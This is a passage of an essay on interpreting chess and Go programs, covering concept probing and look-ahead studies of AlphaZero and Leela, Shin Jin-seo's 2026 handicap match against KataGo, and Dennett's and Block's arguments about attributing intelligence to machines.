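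McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out the exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the capture.

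The concepts appeared in a sensible order during AlphaZero's million training steps. Material began to influence its evaluation after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network also began to favor standard opening moves.

Players who say that AlphaZero knows the value of a queen or cares about king safety therefore have some support. The results are also evidence against the idea that a program without human teachers must judge chess in wholly alien terms. But McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network may represent something that tends to accompany the human concept. A probe for liberties might likewise work on nearly all Go positions even if KataGo miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups.

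### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared successive versions of AlphaZero, from 16,000 to 128,000 training steps. He received 100 games between each pair and described how the versions differed before he saw the measurements. In his view, the version from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, which the version from 32,000 had largely corrected. He thought the next version was better mainly at king safety, and the last had a much deeper understanding of which attacks would succeed.

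Kramnik's impression agrees well with the measurements, and this is one of the few cases where researchers have compared an expert's impression of a program with its internal activity. He had some help, since he presumably knew which version had trained longer, and human beginners also learn about material first. His remarks about king safety are more impressive because they are more specific.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the researchers had the versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be weaker than that. Quiet openings produced more draws, which reduce the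 Elo difference. The gains in quiet openings also did not catch up later, although one might expect them to if AlphaZero learned positional play second.

Impressions of a program's taste in openings are less reliable. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the versions' preferred replies in the Ruy Lopez opening. Two versions gave the Berlin defence, which Kramnik had championed, probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent. The other two gave it less than 8 per cent and preferred the more traditional pawn move. A player who met only one version could easily have mistaken its preference for a considered judgement, when it depended on the random starting point.

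### Looking ahead without search

People often compare a policy network's first choice to intuition, as Egri-Nagy and Törmänen did. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether that choice already involves looking ahead. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each square. They ran it without search, so it received only the current position.

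In one of the researchers' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing moves to h4 until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the changed square had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

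The same pattern appeared across about 22,500 puzzles. In one middle layer, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the activations for the most influential unrelated square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

The information also had to get from h4 to g6. Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads, and one of Leela's heads often passed it from the square of the later move to that of the earlier one. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe could also predict the square of White's second move with 92 per cent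 accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

A player who says that Leela saw the checkmate coming is therefore right in a fairly strong sense, at least for puzzles like this one. The finding also blurs the contrast between an intuitive network and a calculating search. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller network did not, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

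In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied how Leela handles alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of about a half. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it evaluates both lines. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting each side's moves separately, but the signal for the seventh, the player's own fourth move, was weak.

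Leela's look-ahead is less uniform than a program's search. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed, as in the example. When the first three moves went to three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz could not determine whether Leela was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

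Whether Leela plans depends partly on what counts as a plan. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish looking ahead through concrete moves from planning, in which longer-term goals organise a series of moves. The experiments with Leela are evidence of looking ahead. When grandmasters say that a program has a plan, they often mean planning in the longer-term sense, for instance that it intends to improve its knight and then open the centre.

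According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman found a head in Maia-3, a small chess network, that suppresses "aimless" knight moves. Nakamichi's shogi players took moves that achieved nothing as signs of a program. A network can apparently learn to avoid some of these moves through one component, without representing a general goal.

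### Winning moves that Leela drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the part of the network that selects the move, skipping the remaining layers. Leela was rated only about 1,100 when it selected moves after 12 of its 15 layers, but about 2,270 when it used all 15.

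In many puzzles, an earlier layer of Leela's network ranked the winning move first, but the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them and ended in checkmate in nearly half. Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, in which Leela played the wrong move instead of the sacrifice, they got similar results to those for puzzles it solved, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 97 per cent of cases, Leela's own value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose. An observer would therefore be wrong to conclude that Leela had not found the sacrifice.

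Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safety too strongly. Using ordinary positions rather than puzzles, they calculated how to change Leela's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. When they made this change in a late layer, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

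This is good evidence that Leela's bias toward safety contributes to the problem, but it may not be the whole cause. With the change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in the separate set that it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles tend to have forcing solutions, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them, whatever the reason it had failed before. The researchers also measured safety with terms from Stockfish's formula, which may not match how Leela evaluates it.

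The shogi professionals thought that programs found strong moves because they had no fear. Leela's network, however, has a tendency that works rather like caution and sometimes makes Leela miss a win. With enough search, the complete program finds the winning moves again, so its opponents may never notice this tendency and the program can look fearless.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar case in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues broke the network's activity into simpler features and changed these to see which affected each move. Some carried information about the bishop that supported the checkmate and about the enemy rook's defence. They traced the checkmate's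 low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence around one of White's own pawns. Their account covers a single decision, and they present it only as a possible explanation for such blind spots.

### How Leela Zero judges ladders

Go players can often judge a ladder at a glance. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends to get two, and the attacker takes one away again. The chase zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge, where the defender loses the group. If another of the defender's stones stands in the way, even a distant one, the group usually escapes. In the forum post *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela, a strong Australian amateur, writes that a ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves to read.

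Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, asks whether Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, needs search to determine if a ladder works or whether its policy network can do so alone. Du identified a very small set of components in the network that cause its judgement of ladders.

This supports the impression that the program can assess a ladder without playing it out in its search. It also suggests that the network handles ladders with a specialised mechanism instead of a general understanding of the whole board. But these components might follow the ladder step by step, or they might respond to stones along its path. Locating the components does not show which method they use, and an opponent could see no difference until the method fails.

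Knowing how the network counts liberties would also be useful, since the ring attack on KataGo works to some extent on Leela Zero too. A reader commenting on Du's post recommended studying eyes first, which should be easier because the network only has to count to two.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers who probe a network for human concepts can find only those that people have already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that chess players did not have, and then teach players those ideas. They cite move 37 as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

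They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had rejected. For each concept they looked for a list of weights *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z stands for the network's activations. Suppose that two units have activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 0) along the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along the rejected one. The weights (1, 0) satisfy the condition, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. Whatever the first unit measures, the preferred line has more of it. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

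Of the concepts found this way, the researchers kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. This second test measures novelty only by how AlphaZero's network represents the games, so it cannot prove that no person had ever thought of a concept.

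The four students were Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper does not link the scores to names:

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Apparent gain in puzzles |
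|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw. Together, the four players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the four may have learned a specific concept or just become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the weaker network, which learned more from examples of the concept.

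Their comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, then retreated it to e3 after a black pawn advanced to drive it away. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the squares around Black's king. In one line, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't advanced. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what was wrong with Black's pawn.

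In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but two of the four new ones after studying the analysis.

So a move can look alien because the expert does not yet know the reason for it, though they may be able to understand and use that reason once they learn it. This weakens the view that such moves are beyond human comprehension. But it does not show that AlphaZero chose the move for the reason the grandmaster gives, because the weights *v* come without a verbal explanation and the grandmasters supplied their own.

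Some lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on the concept of gaining space while behind in material, but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They suspect that the players trusted more familiar strategies even after learning to see the new idea.

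## Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, has studied with programs for most of his career, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had only a short time to learn its ideas. His nickname, "shintelligence", comes from his precise calculation and accuracy, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo, the program most Korean professionals train with. He knew far more about this opponent than Kasparov or Lee Sedol had known about theirs.

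### Terms and results

Shin played Black with two handicap stones. *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) reports that he chose this handicap himself. He thought that nobody could beat today's programs on even terms, that three stones would favour him, and that two were worth a try. KataGo received half a point of komi. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed after the match, estimates that Black started about 18 points ahead.

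Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. According to Morse, KataGo played without two of its features: pondering, which means searching during the opponent's turn, and a setting for handicap games.

Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points in 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). That game took about four hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo can have used at most 48 minutes for its 145 or so moves, so Shin thought for about four hours. On 21 July he won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves.

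### The distant approach

KataGo opened the first game with a three-space high approach. An approach is a stone played near an opponent's stone in a corner, and this one was unusually far away, with three empty points between the two. Morse calls it move 3, apparently counting Shin's two handicap stones as moves 1 and 2.

Morse recalled from an interview that Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would play moves to exploit him rather than the best moves. He therefore defended too much. This left him needing more, so he became too aggressive, invaded the centre and lost the fight that followed.

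Morse's account is second-hand, and he introduced it with "I think he said". Korean newspaper reports support parts of it. Segye Ilbo wrote that an unexpected early move preceded Shin's heavy defeat, and Shin told Busan Ilbo that the first game was the hardest of the three. But the claim that Shin sensed an attempt to exploit him comes from Morse's memory.

Shin also told Busan Ilbo that he had at first feared the challenge and seen it as "a kind of wall", but grew more confident as he prepared. Fan Hui and Lee had also compared AlphaGo to a wall, but they meant that it showed no reaction, while Shin meant that the task was difficult. A player who starts out expecting to be outplayed may be quick to see a strange move as a trap.

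### The setting for handicap games

The move misled Morse too. He assumed that KataGo was using playout doubling advantage, a setting for handicap games that makes it play as if it could search more than its opponent. A playout here is the same as a visit.

According to Morse, KataGo trained by playing against itself with unequal amounts of search. One side might get 800 visits a move and the other 50, a 16-fold difference, or four doublings. From these games it learned which risky moves work against an opponent who searches less.

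Suppose KataGo is 18 points behind, and an ordinary move would keep it there. An odd move would leave it 20 points behind if Black answers well and 10 points behind if Black makes a mistake. If Black makes that mistake 5% of the time, the odd move leaves KataGo 19.5 points behind on average, so the ordinary move is better. If Black makes it 30% of the time, the average is 17 points and the odd move is better.

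If this setting was on, Shin's reported impression would have been close to the truth, because KataGo would have been choosing moves that were somewhat worse against perfect replies but gained more from mistakes. The mistakes it modeled would still have been those of a weaker copy of itself, since it had no information about Shin.

But Morse reports that the setting was off, so the move has no good explanation. KataGo's search is slightly random in which moves it examines, so in theory it could have found this one by chance. Morse considers that "astoundingly unlikely" and says something very unusual must have happened.

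If he is right about how rare the move is, the move is also evidence against the report. Suppose KataGo plays it one time in ten with the setting on and one time in 1,000 with it off. Someone who was 95 per cent sure that the setting was off should, after seeing the move, think it about 84 per cent likely that the setting was on. These figures are invented, and the configuration may have had some other fault. Because KataGo is open-source, anyone with the match version and settings could run the opening many times to measure how often it plays the move with the setting on and off.

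### The corner in the second game

In the second game, the players followed a long joseki, an established sequence of moves for both sides, in the lower right corner. Morse calls it the most famous and the biggest of the joseki that fill up space, and says people still make many mistakes in it in serious games.

Shin made none, because he had memorised KataGo's answers. *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that he had spent more than a month preparing his strategy for the game. The sequence also settled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to make up its deficit.

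Morse suggests that KataGo went along with this because it could not account for an opponent playing from memory. In self-play, its opponents had to find each move by searching, so a complicated fight looked like a good chance for the side that was behind. Shin, however, only had to remember what came next. This explanation is plausible, but KataGo may simply have rated each move in the sequence as the best available.

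Later in the game, Shin got into another fight with KataGo and survived, which Morse says nobody had done before. People who ran KataGo at home with far more visits and time got some different moves. Morse hesitated to call KataGo's moves mistakes, but he thought it might have won with the handicap setting on.

### The points that Shin gave away

In the third game, Shin avoided fighting and concentrated on territory, a strategy the Seoul Shinmun credited for his win. His lead shrank from about 18.5 points at the start to 11.5 at the end. Morse thought Shin had given up most of those seven points on purpose, by choosing slightly weaker moves that made the rest of the game simpler.

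Seven points over about 110 moves is an average loss of 0.06 points a move. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, in their work on cheating, had thought even the world's best player would struggle to keep it down to 0.20. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Shin's figure leaves out any points KataGo gave back, and a quiet game offers fewer chances to go wrong. Still, a cheating test that ignored how simple the game was might have flagged him.

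AlphaGo had also given away points when it was ahead in 2016. KataGo does this much less because its network predicts the final score, and it chooses moves based on both that score and the chance of winning. It rates a win by five points above a win by half a point. It also rates a loss by 10 points above a loss by 20, which may be why it kept playing sensible moves from 18 points down. AlphaGo ignored the margin, and its moves became bizarre once it was losing to Lee.

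Shin can count points and judge how much could still go wrong, but he cannot calculate his chance of winning as a program does. He told Busan Ilbo that he had felt sure of winning before move 100 because he did not expect the territories to change much. His description best fits the third game.

### Reading intent and knowing the program

After the last game, Shin said that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *“AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다”...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). The website Live in the Future quotes him in English as saying, "I simply copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting" and to frequent, easy losses. He lost only one game of the match, so he was presumably including practice games.

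Copying would have this effect if KataGo's main advantage is its judgement. A player who copies its moves reaches positions that KataGo rates highly but still has to judge them without its help. Morse believes that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was much better at judging which of two very different positions was worth more. Shin had drawn a similar conclusion in January 2019, at 18, just after losing to HanDol, a Korean program. "There was a big difference in judgment," he said, according to Aju News.

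Morse's comparison is hard to check because Shin had hours to calculate and KataGo had seconds. But it would explain why simplifying helped, since each settled area leaves one less thing to judge.

In the first game, if Morse's account is right, Shin tried to infer KataGo's aim from a single move and could not test his guess during the game. In the other two games, he had more success relying on things he could test at home on his own copy of KataGo, such as how it answers a joseki and what happens when someone fights it.

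Three games are weak evidence for that, however. A player with handicap stones would also try to simplify against a stronger person. Knowing how a program works can also mislead. The idea that KataGo was playing to exploit Shin was a claim about how the program works, and a reasonable one for anybody who knew about the handicap setting.

Shin still imitated programs to some extent, and he won the second game partly by repeating KataGo's moves in one corner. His advice was more careful in an August interview with 서울신문, where he recommended using AI to analyse opponents and find weaknesses. He warned players against only memorising "blue spots", the program's recommended moves, and encouraged them to work the moves out in their own way.

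### How much the conditions explain

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly reported in September that Shin was the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine had already beaten a KataGo bot without a handicap by encircling its groups, a trick Shin did not use. Shin told Busan Ilbo that he did not think he had beaten AI, but that he was now convinced people could narrow the gap.

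A sceptic could attribute the result to the handicap and the reduced settings. Professionals often play casual two-stone games against FineArt, a Chinese program, and Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 per cent of them. If Shin had the same 10 per cent chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been less than 3 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance in each game, it would have been 22 per cent.

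His chances were therefore probably better than a typical professional's against FineArt, and several differences may explain this. He is much stronger than most professionals, and he had five hours instead of a minute a move, a month to prepare and large prizes to play for. KataGo did not calculate during his turns and, according to Morse, had no handicap setting. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences mattered.

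Morse suspects that KataGo's lack of aggression explains the size of the last win, because professionals who beat FineArt usually win by no more than 3.5 points. But a more aggressive program can also lose by more when its risks fail. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year, and Morse has heard that KataGo may have both features on next time, still with two stones. Having both on should make the match a better test. Shin has also said he would like to try harder conditions.

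### Does the strangeness fade?

AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee changed how people play, but Morse saw nothing in this match that would do the same. Professionals have studied with programs for years, and many moves that once looked alien now look ordinary.

The distant approach still looked strange to Morse, mainly because KataGo itself hardly ever plays it. He was familiar enough with the program to have a good sense of what it normally does. Commentators had found move 37 strange because no person would play it, though later versions of KataGo rated it as quite normal.

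That skill is useful because an unusual move can be a clue that somebody has changed the settings, but it does not show an observer what the program has calculated. Morse once studied a game that KataGo played against itself and concluded that one side had failed to foresee a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead, which would leave the other side winning by two points. The person who ran the game had the program's data, which showed that KataGo had not missed the move. According to Morse, KataGo was trying to avoid losing by a point and headed for that position because it was the most complicated way to do so.

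### How human Go has changed

Players have also come to play more like programs. Minkyu Shin of City University of Hong Kong and his colleagues studied 5.8 million moves from tournament games played between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, they rated each move by comparing KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning with the estimate for a program's choice.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and related research. Contact with Go programs is associated with better moves and more new ones, but also with players settling on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Rating moves with KataGo makes some improvement almost certain, because players who copy its moves will score well whether or not they understand them.

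Cerioli and colleagues themselves measured how far different parts of the board depend on each other. They adapted the method of the earlier study of tension in chess, by some of the same researchers. The items in their network are connected groups of stones and contested zones, which are empty areas where KataGo is unsure who will end up with the territory. To find the links, they place a stone for the player to move on a random empty point and see how KataGo's predictions change. After many trials, the link between items i and j has the strength

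w = F(d) · |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| · √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here Δ is the change in an item's predicted ownership, F(d) shrinks as the distance between the items grows, and E depends on the size of a zone or the liberties of a group. Suppose three trials shift a group by 0.2, −0.1 and 0, and a nearby zone by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.06, 0.02 and 0, which average about 0.027, so the group and the zone are linked. If the zone had shifted by 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the products would have cancelled out and there would be no link.

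As in chess, the tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. For each four-year period from 1980 to 2026, the researchers averaged tension over about 150 professional games and summed it over the first 200 moves. Tension rose from 1980 to 2026, and a straight line accounts for 64 per cent of the variation between periods. After 2016, tension in professional games was close to that in Leela Zero's games, which was slightly higher around the middle of the game.

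This probably didn't happen just because players got stronger. Among players ranked from 18 kyu to 9 dan, tension falls with skill because beginners crowd their stones together in local fights, whereas in chess it rises with skill. Since 2016, professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the programs in computer tournaments did the reverse, so professionals were not simply copying where programs put their stones.

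The timing weakens the claim in the paper's title. Tension was fairly stable until it began to rise in about 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues connect this rise with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to learn from them. Something else probably started the rise, such as a change in fashion or in the mix of tournaments and players. The peak from 2016 to 2019 fits AlphaGo's influence much better.

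The study also found that human error rates climb through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' rates stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to play more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as programs do. That fits Shin's complaint about copying AI moves. The study does not report the tension of his games against KataGo, but his plan for the third was to settle as much of the board as possible early.

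## When an expert's impression is evidence about a machine's reasoning

Shin Jin-seo prepared for KataGo partly by learning how it responded to particular moves, and in the first game he apparently also tried to work out what it was aiming for. Players often predict a program's moves from the aims they attribute to it, and these predictions are often good. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what such success shows. Many of the players' remarks are true almost by definition if predicting a program this way is enough to establish that it has aims, but they need other support if the process inside the program also counts.

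### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A player taking the physical stance traces the electrical events inside the machine, which is possible in principle but too laborious to be practical. A player taking the design stance follows the program's instructions and predicts the move correctly unless the machine breaks down. A player taking the intentional stance ignores the mechanism and works out the most reasonable move given the machine's goals and information.

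Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the instructions. An opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was to treat them as rational. He admitted that such predictions are risky, because they assume the program is well designed. They also fail when the opponent is too weak to work out the best move, as everyone now is against the strongest programs.

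Dennett did not claim in the 1971 paper that the computer really has beliefs. He wrote that people will make the same predictions whether they call what they attribute to it beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", and he described the machine's rationality as "pinched and artificial". Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that being a believer consists entirely in being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably. One of his examples is a chess computer that will not take a knight because it knows that doing so would lose a rook, and it does not want that.

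The strategy rarely identifies the exact move. But Dennett pointed out that, of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If there are 35 legal moves, narrowing them to six equally likely ones raises the chance of guessing correctly from 3 to 17 per cent.

Dennett's definition of a believer excludes a lectern, because saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we did not already know. A thermostat barely qualifies. Its states are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it. Dennett therefore held that his definition, though it mentions only behaviour, severely limits what can be going on inside a genuine believer.

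On this view, a player's impression gains support when it helps the player make correct predictions they could not have made without it. Saying that a machine "wants to win" adds little predictive value to saying that it "plays well". Kasparov's theory that Deep Blue drifted when it had nothing to attack was more useful, because he could use it to choose which positions to aim for.

### The queen that came out early

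The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes Dennett's best-known example of such a prediction, from his review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program stated that the queen should come out early.

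A program's formula might add 0.05 pawns for every square that its queen, rooks, bishops and knights can move to. After both sides advance their king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares. From g4 it could reach 14, so moving it there adds 0.5 pawns. The usual knight move to f3 adds nothing, because the knight gains two squares and a rook gains one, but the queen loses three. With a short search, the program will therefore tend to bring its queen out, although the formula has no specific term for doing so.

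Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like structures in the mind, and Dennett meant the example as an objection to this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard reply is that a program must store its data explicitly, such as the positions of the pieces, but can follow a rule without storing a statement of it. Whether or not this reply succeeds, a player can be right about the program's habit even if a search of the code finds nothing that corresponds to it.

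The player could still be wrong about the cause of the habit. They might say that the program overrates early attacks, when it only counts squares. The two explanations predict different moves. A program that overrated attacks would send its queen towards the enemy king, while this one would be as likely to send it to an open square on the other side of the board.

### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is finite, so a team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next sentence from it.

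Block wrote that although the machine would have a sensible reply to anything, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He ruled out only processes that are too simple, and accepted that Martians with a psychology quite different from ours could be intelligent.

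Block also gave a chess example, which he had been told was a true story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are in effect playing each other. Jones either draws both games or wins one and loses the other, so he always scores one point in total. Both opponents face a grandmaster's moves and may think Jones is a genius.

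If one of the grandmasters sensed a long-term plan in Jones's moves, there probably was one, but it was the other grandmaster's. Similarly, when a player faces a cheat, the moves may be good evidence that someone or something worked them out but poor evidence that the opponent did.

### Endgame tablebases

Chess has a real but limited version of Block's machine. An endgame tablebase stores the result of every position with a small number of pieces, usually along with the number of moves to the end. In such a position, a program with a tablebase looks up the positions its legal moves lead to and chooses the best, so it does not need to search or evaluate.

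ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes how programmers build a tablebase backwards from checkmate. They list every legal position and find those in which the defender is checkmated. They then mark a position 1 if the attacker can checkmate in one move, 2 if every legal move by the defender leads to a 1, and 3 if the attacker can move to a 2. They continue until they can mark no more positions. The attacker cannot force a win from any position left unmarked.

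This example has a white king on b6, a white rook and a black king:

| Mark | Black king | White rook | To move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a8 | c8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | a8 | c1 | White | The rook can give checkmate on c8 |
| 2 | b8 | c1 | Black | The king's only legal move is to a8 |
| 3 | b8 | c2 | White | The rook can move to c1 |

In the last position, a chess teacher would call the rook's move to c1 a waiting move because it changes only whose turn it is, and Black then has to move into the corner. This explains very well why the move works, but the program found it by searching for the number 2.

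In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a complete endgame table for queen against rook, an ending with about 1.9 million positions. According to ChessBase, he joked that a program with such a table plays the ending "as well as god". Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a win that takes 243 moves, a record at the time. Programmers have since completed the tables for up to seven pieces, and Sadmine (2023) used them to study the mistakes that the strongest modern programs still make in endgames.

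People who know these endings well tend to describe them as perfect or incomprehensible. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Frederic Friedel calls the play of endgame programs "completely incomprehensible". He recalls a one-dollar bet in which a man brought in Artur Yusupov, one of the world's best grandmasters, to play against the table for him. Yusupov failed, and Friedel kept the dollar. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) uses the phrase "god chess" and says that "better" and "worse" lose their meaning when every result is known. In ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, the writer describes a strange feeling on seeing some of the solutions, which he attributes to the richness of chess rather than to a sense of inadequacy.

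None of these reactions describes a mind at work, though most come from writers for one company, and Yusupov's failure is evidence of how hard the ending is, not of what he thought of the moves. Kasparov, by contrast, sensed a new kind of intelligence in Deep Blue, which played much less accurately than a tablebase. Perhaps a program seems intelligent when its moves are strong and the observer can also find reasons for them, as Nakamichi and Ito suggested for shogi. The people who commented on the tablebase's moves also knew that they came from a table, which may have affected their reactions.

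Block's programmers thought of every reply themselves, so a witty remark by his machine was really theirs, whereas nobody thought of the moves in a tablebase's 243-move win before a computer worked backwards to it. But Block wrote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. A tablebase is therefore a fair example for him, and it shows that perfect play in a small part of chess requires neither a plan nor anyone who understands the moves.

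### Dennett's reply

Tablebases are practical only for positions with few pieces, and a game of chess starts with 32. According to ChessBase, the partial tables for eight pieces take up 70 terabytes, and the full set should take more than 700.

Block's conversation machine has the same problem. He considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A chess table that stored one reply to every possible sequence of an opponent's moves would need about 35⁴⁰, or 10⁶², entries to last for 40 moves, if the opponent had 35 legal moves each time. Storing positions instead of sequences would save a lot of space, but the table would still be far too large.

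Dennett raised this objection at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in the work required. He later called Block's machine a "Giant Lookup Table fantasy", in a remark quoted in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes a related argument in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no machine could pass such a test by memorising its answers.

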